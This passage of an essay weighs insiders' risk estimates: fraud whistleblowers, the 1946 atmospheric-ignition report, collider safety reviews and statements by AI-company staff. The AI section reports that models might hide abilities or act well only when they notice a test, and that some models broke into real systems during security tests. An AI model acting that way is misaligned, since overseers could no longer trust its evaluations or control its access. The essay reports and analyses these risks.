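| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11.2% |

Few large frauds can happen without some employees knowing. Employees exposed more of the frauds than any other group, but only about one in six. Their true share may be higher, because employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists who exposed frauds. In health care, where employees can claim a reward for exposing fraud against the government, they exposed 7 of 17 cases.

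Ten of the employees or employee groups stayed anonymous. Of those whose names became public, 82 percent said they were fired, quit under pressure or lost important responsibilities. One was George Galatis, an engineer who raised safety problems at a nuclear plant owned by Northeast Utilities. Co-workers turned against him, and he said he would not do it again.

The 82 percent reflects more than retaliation. Dyck and colleagues had no comparison group of silent employees at the same companies, some of whom must also have lost their jobs when the fraud came out. In some cases it was unclear whether the dismissal or the disclosure came first. One whistleblower, a vice president at the hospital company HealthSouth, went to prison for his own part in the fraud. But employees who expected the worst treatment probably kept quiet, so the figure may understate the retaliation that most employees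 would face.

Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent when somebody else outside the company exposed it. Journalists who broke such stories had somewhat better careers afterwards than colleagues in similar jobs. The people with the best access to the evidence therefore seem to have suffered the most for exposing fraud.

### What a fair count would need

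Boisjoly is famous because Challenger exploded. If the shuttle had landed safily, his objection would probably have been forgotten, like other requests for delay. Investigators search the files for warnings after a disaster, but few people search the files of projects that went well, so a list of famous warnings makes insiders look more accurate than they are.

Invented figures for 1,000 risky projects show how large the effect can be:

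| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider warned | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Nobody warned | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

An investigator who looks only at disasters will find that insiders warned of 80 percent of them, but disaster followed only 14 percent of all warnings. The warnings are still useful, because a project with one is about 30 times as likely to end in disaster as a project without one. Delaying a project every time an insider warns is worthwhile if the delay prevents the disaster and costs less than 14 percent of the expected loss from one.

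No one has the real numbers for this table. Dyck and colleagues began with 501 lawsuits against large American companies and screened out 285, mostly because courts had dismissed them or they had settled for little money. Law firms often sue when a share price drops, so these figures don't show how often employees' warnings were mistaken. The study also omits frauds that nobody discovered or that companies stopped early.

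A fair count of how often insiders warn first would start with warnings that insiders recorded before anyone knew the outcome, such as every safety objection at a sample of companies over ten years. It would include companies that never had an accident, and reassurances as well as warnings. Researchers would also have to check whether outsiders had given the same warning earlier, as they had with some of the General Electric engineers' broader claims.

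To score a warning, researchers would need it to include a probability and a time limit. If engineers gave each launch in a set a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, researchers would have to check whether about a tenth failed. Boisjoly could not give a number, and Minor's letter set no date by which the danger to all life would arise. Warnings from AI researchers who have resigned over safety are also hard to score so far, because many concern systems that do not exist yet.

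Warnings are hardest to classify as right or wrong when people act on them. General Electric strengthened the Mark I containments after engineers found forces that the original design had left out, so nobody can observe how the original structures would have held up in an accident. Even if the repairs prevented a disaster, someone who checked only whether one occurred would count Bridenbaugh's warning as a false alarm.

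## Cases in which insiders' reassurance held up

Challenger, Fukushima and the mortgage crash are famous because they were disasters. Anyone who judges insiders by such cases alone will conclude that they underestimate risk, even if their estimates are accurate. Suppose the engineers on 1,000 projects all put the chance of a disaster at 1 percent, and all of them are right. About ten projects will end in disaster. A historian who studies only those projects will find that every team was 99 percent sure of safety, and will miss the roughly 990 other teams that were just as sure.

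A fairer sample would include cases in which insiders dismissed a danger and no harm followed, as when James Watson called the fears about recombinant DNA imaginary. Physicists have also considered whether a bomb test or a particle collider could destroy the Earth, concluded that it could not, and gone ahead. The physicists' cases have their own selection problem, because if they had been wrong, nobody would be here to study the mistake.

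### Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere

While the United States was developing the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller worried that its heat might make nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so each layer of burning air might ignite the next. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division. They concluded the bomb would not ignite the air.

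Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the first atomic test. For fusion to spread, it must heat the air faster than the air loses heat. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away, and air is too transparent to trap the radiation. The three physicists divided the losses by the gains to get a safety factor, and the reaction dies out if this factor is above 1.

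"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, examined whether a nuclear explosion could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air. It used pessimistic assumptions, for example that two nitrogen nuclei react every time they touch. Even so, it found that the heated air would always lose energy faster than the reactions produced it. The safety factor, which is the ratio of energy lost to energy produced, fell to about 1.6 at a temperature of roughly 100 billion degrees Celsius.

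That margin is thin, but no bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature. The physicists calculated that the hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres to keep enough of its energy. Heating the nuclei in that much air would take complete fission of more than a million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. The first atomic bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

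A hydrogen bomb could be much larger, so the physicists also considered what would happen if one did heat enough air. According to the abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, light would carry off extra energy as it collided with hot electrons, which would stop the reaction.

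Teller wanted to build a hydrogen bomb, so he had an interest in this conclusion. But he and his co-authors wrote that they could not exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn, and that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and good experimental data were lacking. In October 1945, Teller had told a colleague that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then relying on calculations that extrapolated further from known facts.

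In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent traces a well-known estimate of the risk. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent found nothing in the 1946 report that would yield such a figure. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was "far, far too large".

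Later work supports the conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a fusion reaction. Igniting the oceans would take about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and a bomb about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever tested. Weapons designers have also found fusion hard to sustain even in materials chosen for the purpose.

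### What physicists feared from colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. After public alarm, the laboratory's director asked four physicists to examine three possible disasters. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), firmly ruled out all three.

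One fear was that a particle collision would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Busza and colleagues calculated that, even on extreme assumptions, gravity in a collision would be about 10²² times too weak to form a black hole.

Another concern about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was that empty space might not be in its most stable state. A violent enough collision could then start a bubble of more stable vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. But cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy have occurred in the region of space and time from which a bubble could have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. Dividing RHIC's total by the cosmic-ray total gives a rough upper limit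 on the risk of 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

The hardest danger to rule out was the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks along with the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. A dangerous strangelet would absorb one nucleus after another until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable even in tiny lumps, the lumps would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Busza and colleagues considered each of these conditions unlikely.

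They also pointed to the Moon, which has no atmosphere and has survived about 10²⁸ cosmic-ray collisions between iron nuclei. However, a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is almost at rest, so any strangelet produced would fly off at high speed and probably break up in the lunar soil. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to survive. The limit on the risk therefore depends on which natural collisions count as similar to RHIC's. The physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz avoided the problem of speed by considering collisions in open space, where slow strangelets would later fall into stars and make them explode.

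| Evidence | Limit on the chance of disaster in ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron at lower energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon: heavier nuclei hitting iron at lower energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon: heavier nuclei hitting iron at RHIC's energy | None | No limit |
| Stars: gold hitting gold at RHIC's energy | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

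The last column multiplies each limit by the world population at the time, about 6 billion.

### Kent's criticism and the reply

Dar and colleagues called their limit of 1 in 50 million "safe and stringent". Kent objected that it still allowed an expected 120 deaths, and that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The British target for nuclear waste was a yearly risk below 1 in a million for an accident that might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to an accident that might kill everyone on Earth would require a yearly risk below about 10⁻¹⁵.

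The first version of the Brookhaven review was worse. In it, Busza and colleagues described as "comfortable" a margin that allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. Kent suspects that they misunderstood what the Moon's survival could prove. Under the assumptions behind that limit, if the chance of a disaster at RHIC was *p*, then

$$P(\text{Moon survives}) = e^{-10{,}000\,p}$$

If a disaster at RHIC were certain, the Moon would have had essentially no chance of surviving. But if the probability of a disaster were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving, so its survival is little evidence against a risk of that size.

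Busza and colleagues accepted much of this. In a revised version of their paper, they improved their calculations, removed the reassuring descriptions and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. They conceded that on worst-case assumptions no purely empirical limit was fully satisfactory. For example, a strangelet might last long enough to be dangerous on Earth but decay before it could fall into a star. They now relied mainly on physical arguments against dangerous strangelets, and thanked Kent for his correspondence. De Rújula was less receptive, and told New Scientist it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

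The physicists were probably right that RHIC was safe, but one of the arguments they used to reassure the public was wrong. Kent did not claim that the collider was dangerous. The figures are upper limits, so the risk could be zero, and he noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that loopholes in the empirical bounds do not affect the theoretical arguments. But the government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the original review, and Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory was still directing the public to the uncorrected version.

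### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, reviewed the safety of its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2003 and again before it opened in 2008. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes of collisions on Earth, and about 10³¹ in the visible universe.

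In some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space, the LHC could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate almost instantly, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had observed such evaporation. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano therefore assumed that the black holes would not evaporate, and that they would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside dense stars.

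The result depends on the distance below which extra dimensions would make gravity stronger. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. These ranges overlap, so together they cover every distance.

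CERN's management commissioned the 2008 safety review of the Large Hadron Collider, and four of its five authors worked at CERN, so they had an interest in a reassuring answer. Critics had questioned the assumption that any microscopic black holes the collider produced would evaporate. The review kept the evaporation argument but added a second one, based on the survival of dense stars, that does not depend on that assumption.

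### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Mangano once mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human calculation is that reliable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk applies only if the argument behind it is sound, which is the objection that Lipsitch and Inglesby raised against Fouchier. If *r* is the calculated risk, *f* the chance that the argument is flawed and *c* the chance of a catastrophe if it is, then

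$$\text{total risk} = (1-f)\,r + f\,c$$

Suppose a report puts a risk at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over 1 in a million. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, so lowering the original figure would hardly change the total.

Experts do make such mistakes. American weapons designers expected the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The calculation by Dar and colleagues had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues note that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere, far above the calculated risk.

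Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe would be if the safety argument failed, so the formula does not show that the LHC is dangerous. Ord and colleagues calculated that, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, this probability would have to be below 0.15 percent to keep the expected deaths under 1,000. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. But many errors in a safety report would leave the danger unchanged. Kent's criticisms, for example, weakened the limits for RHIC but gave no reason to think that strangelets exist.

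Having several arguments for safety also reduces the problem, because all of them would have to be wrong at once. To be dangerous, black holes would have to avoid evaporating, lose their electric charge and yet leave dense stars intact. But the arguments share some physics, so they could fail together.

### Why survival proves little

Surviving a risk does not prove that it was small, as the Shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster showed. Survival is even weaker evidence about risks to all life on Earth, because people can only ever observe that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is (Tegmark and Bostrom 2005, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*). The Moon, other planets and distant stars are better evidence, because in most scenarios we could have seen them destroyed and survived. This does not work for a vacuum bubble, which would reach us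 at the same moment as the light from the first objects it destroyed. The calculation behind the limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for RHIC did not account for this.

Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct the error using the Earth's age. If catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such a natural catastrophe strikes a planet at most about once in a billion years, and that the yearly risk from colliders is below 10⁻¹².

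By then, RHIC had run for five years on a safety case with this gap. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that their correction also contained a fundamental error, because most of the catastrophes in question would not prevent planets from forming.

### How these reassurances differed from the failures

The physicists wrote out their reasoning step by step, so others could check it and build on it. Kent showed exactly what the Brookhaven physicists had misjudged, and they corrected it. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) later extended the black-hole analysis to a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy. NASA's managers never properly explained their figure of 1 in 100,000, so nobody could say which step was wrong.

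The bomb report was less open, since at first only people with access to secret documents could check it. But the physics it used was widely known, and Bethe published his own explanation in March 1946.

The evidence also did not depend on how well the operator ran the experiment. CERN's safety argument relied on the fact that cosmic rays hit the Moon, and the argument that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere relied on how nitrogen loses heat. Either argument could still have been wrong, but not because of a careless employee or a missed inspection. Fouchier published his calculation too, but he multiplied the benefits of safeguards that a single mistake could disable together.

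Making an argument public does not guarantee that it is correct either. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His argument was public and did not rely on anyone's safeguards, but his answer was more than 100 times too low. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth.

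## Employees and companies that develop AI

Estimates of the risk from future AI rest mostly on judgment, because there is no record of machines more capable than people. Physicists, by contrast, could cite the Moon's survival under cosmic rays as evidence that collisions were safe before anyone switched on a collider. Many of the people best informed about AI work for the companies that build it, which gives them strong financial reasons to play down the danger. Yet some of them publicly give odds of human extinction far higher than the odds NASA's managers gave for losing a single Shuttle.

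### Reasons to expect understatement

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). At that valuation, an employee who owns a hundred-thousandth of the company has shares worth $15 million. If public alarm led to rules that cut the company's value by a fifth, that employee would lose $3 million. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was reportedly aiming for a listing at more than $1 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

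Competition adds to the pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. An employee who thinks the work is too dangerous can therefore expect to hear that stopping would only hand the lead to somebody worse.

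Some employees also had a financial reason not to criticise their company. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the clause within days and said it had never taken such shares from anyone. The silence of people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they had no worries. Soon afterwards, several former employees complained in an open letter that AI companies stifle criticism, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*.

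### What employees have said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research on training AI models, most of it at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested.

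Coxon still had shares in OpenAI, so he had a financial interest in the industry and might gain if Anthropic suffered. But he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors but feared it would do so under pressure, so his resignation was a warning about future conduct.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Spread evenly over ten years, 10 percent is about 1 percent a year. That is similar to the Shuttle engineers' estimate for one flight, but Hubinger's estimate is for the death of everyone on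 Earth.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." This is one manager's impression of his colleagues. If it is right, the pattern is the reverse of NASA's, where managers gave the low estimates of risk.

OpenAI has had similar departures. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on its safety team, left and wrote in The Atlantic that the company had "thrived by trial and error", and that this approach's failures become more serious as the technology improves. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) also quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices. He criticized how the company works but did not accuse his colleagues of hiding what they knew.

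People alarmed about AI risk do not always leave the companies that develop AI. Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026) explains that the signatories wanted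 the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary.

That makes the letter weaker evidence of alarm than a resignation. The biologists who signed the Berg letter in 1974 stopped their own experiments at once, whereas the AI employees kept working and asked for a slowdown that would also apply to their competitors. Signing was also fairly safe for employees whose boss had signed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

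Most employees did not sign the open letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count from the first evening that compares signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8 percent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI, and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Some people who agreed with the letter may not have seen it yet, and the staff totals include people who do no research. Still, the worried employees who make the news could be a minority, even at Anthropic.

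### Surveys of researchers

Surveys avoid this problem by asking people who have not volunteered an opinion. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about this happening because people lost control of AI, the typical answer was 10 percent.

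One person could not consistently give both of these answers. Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction, so the risk from that cause should be no larger than the total risk. Different wording evidently produces different numbers, so a figure such as 10 percent is better evidence that somebody takes the danger seriously than of its exact size.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared experts by type of work. He emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people and received 111 replies. They rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

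| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AI better than the best scientists is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

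Industry respondents were slightly less worried than academics on the first two statements, as affiliation bias would predict, but slightly more favourable to safety work and concern about AI on the last two. These differences are unreliable because the published averages fit a group of only 14 people from industry. The margin of error on the 0.30-point gap in the first row is about 0.7 points. The industry respondents also did not necessarily work for the companies that build the most advanced models.

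The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to be chance, but most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship on AI risk and presumably joined because they were worried. Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about ideas from safety research. About 63 percent of all respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Learning about such ideas may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to read about them.

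The Forecasting Research Institute made a larger comparison using its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose 339 experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It compared each pair of groups on 68 questions from the panel's first three surveys in 2025. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. The excess of 12 is weak evidence of real differences between the groups, because the same people answered many related questions. The institute concluded that the groups' forecasts were largely the same.

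This is some evidence against affiliation bias in AI, but most of the questions were about technical progress, adoption and economic effects. An industry employee could agree with an economist about how fast AI will improve but disagree about whether it will kill people. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip company Nvidia.

In April and May 2026, 57.5 percent of the panel's experts also expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0 percent of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These answers are consistent with Hubinger's, because a person can expect a good outcome and still see a 10 percent chance of a terrible one.

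### Executives who dismiss the danger

The heads of the largest technology companies have mostly expressed little worry about AI. The Obsolete Newsletter collected their statements in late 2024. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he had never worried about AI, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI reaching human level. Some of these statements are old, and the executives may have changed their minds since.

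In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg had tried two years earlier to persuade Elon Musk to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. If the account is accurate, Zuckerberg had a commercial reason to keep public estimates of the risk low, although he may also have believed that the fears were silly.

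Altman's public statements became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In 2015 he said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said he did not think humanity would go extinct. He has since become more cautious again, and in July 2026 he said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development.

Amodei has given different impressions to different audiences. He has put the chance of disaster at 10 to 25 percent, but in a television interview in September 2026, shortly before the share sale, he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), by a critic of the company, is the source of the quotation. The two statements are compatible if Amodei considers 10 percent low, but few viewers would have guessed he meant a number like that.

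### Four explanations for the alarm

Employees' warnings are hard to explain if incentives only push estimates down. Each of these explanations predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The companies recruited people who already feared AI | More concern at companies that present themselves as cautious, and concern that predates the job | Anthropic's staff signed the July letter at about three times OpenAI's rate |
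| Marketing | Warnings that make the product look good and cost the speaker nothing | Warnings came before a share sale, but Coxon gave up shares |
| Sincere belief based on the evidence | Similar estimates from well-informed people with nothing to sell | Researchers' typical answers of 5 to 10 percent |
| Justification by the race | High estimates of the overall danger, with confidence that one's own company reduces it | Coxon's account of his colleagues at Anthropic |

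Fear of the technology draws people into AI companies, the reverse of the sorting in which fear keeps engineers out of a field. This could also explain why senior staff are more worried, if the most worried people joined first. Such sorting would make agreement among colleagues less informative, though it would not make their estimates wrong.

The view that AI companies warn of extinction as a form of marketing has some support. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety. But an admission that the company has no plan for controlling its future products is hard to explain as marketing. The Obsolete Newsletter adds that if fear of extinction sold AI, the heads of Nvidia, Amazon and Meta should be spreading it too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a company that sells chips to everyone gains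 less from a reputation for caution than one competing to be the most trusted developer.

People can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still use the race to justify building it. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as aware of the danger but convinced that no rival would be as responsible. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pressing on. Marks also cited commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors as reasons companies keep building.

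Motivated reasoning can also affect employees' estimates of whether their own work raises or lowers the risk. Suppose an employee believes that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if their company stays out of the race and 15 percent if it takes part, so taking part looks like a duty. If another well-funded competitor makes everyone hurry, the true chance with the company in the race might be 22 percent. The employee has been candid about a large risk but has misjudged their own effect on it in the way that suits their career. Surveys that measure only estimates of the overall chance of extinction cannot detect this error.

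### Anthropic's risk report and its reviewers

Companies also publish official risk assessments, which could understate the danger even when their staff speak freely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by 15 July. It deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from this as low, up from "very low" in February.

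The rating depends on a chain of claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have come to light, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from known problems. It also says that this could be wrong, since the models might be better at hiding their abilities than it believes, or might notice more often that they are being tested. A model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them, which would undermine several of the claims at once.

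METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. The reviewers judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

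Anthropic may have reached the right answer by an unreliable method. Such a method can give an accurate estimate for one generation of models and a wrong one for the next, even if nobody lies. The review was also limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

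A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dealt with AI systems that speed up AI research. The reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but they thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it, and it had revised the threshold since the previous report. An outside reviewer is useful because such a threshold can move a little at a time, as NASA's limits for O-ring damage did.

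METR saw much more private data for a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason, but also a commercial one. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important omissions, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

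### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's share prospectus uses much starker language than its risk report. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It also said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

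The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO prospectus fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of the rocket and AI company SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). They total about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and conceded that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

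The law helps to explain this candour, because investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, while a company loses little by listing one that never materialises. A company writing a prospectus therefore has less incentive to understate risks, and may even have an incentive to overstate them. But readers can't judge from such a warning how likely the danger is, and lawyers routinely include remote ones.

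Anthropic's IPO filing is written for shareholders, and it describes a serious AI accident partly in terms of damaged reputation, public backlash and new regulation. The opinion article *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus for the public.

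### Lobbying and the November statement

Companies' lobbying also offers evidence of what they believe. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. A company can fear AI and still think a particular law is badly written, so opposing a bill doesn't prove that it understates the risk. That explanation is less convincing when a company calls for regulation in general but resists most of the specific proposals.

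Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than the leading proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a public statement against the company. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as an advantage, of dropping its commitment in February to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

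More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Some signatories, including a co-founder of the rival developer xAI, had interests of their own. Others want AI built as fast as possible, so the group could hardly have agreed that Anthropic understates the danger. Their shared complaint was that Anthropic describes the danger and then acts as if its own success were the remedy.

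Anthropic defended itself in September by pointing to its safeguards and its support for industry-wide action. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than another warning. But it came after the company had raised $81 billion, and pausing public releases does not by itself stop a company from building new models.

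### Low risk now and high risk later

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent and Anthropic's rating of "low" are compatible because they apply to different AI systems. The rating covers models that existed in July 2026. Hubinger agreed that the risk from current models was low but said he feared the superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems build their own successors, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

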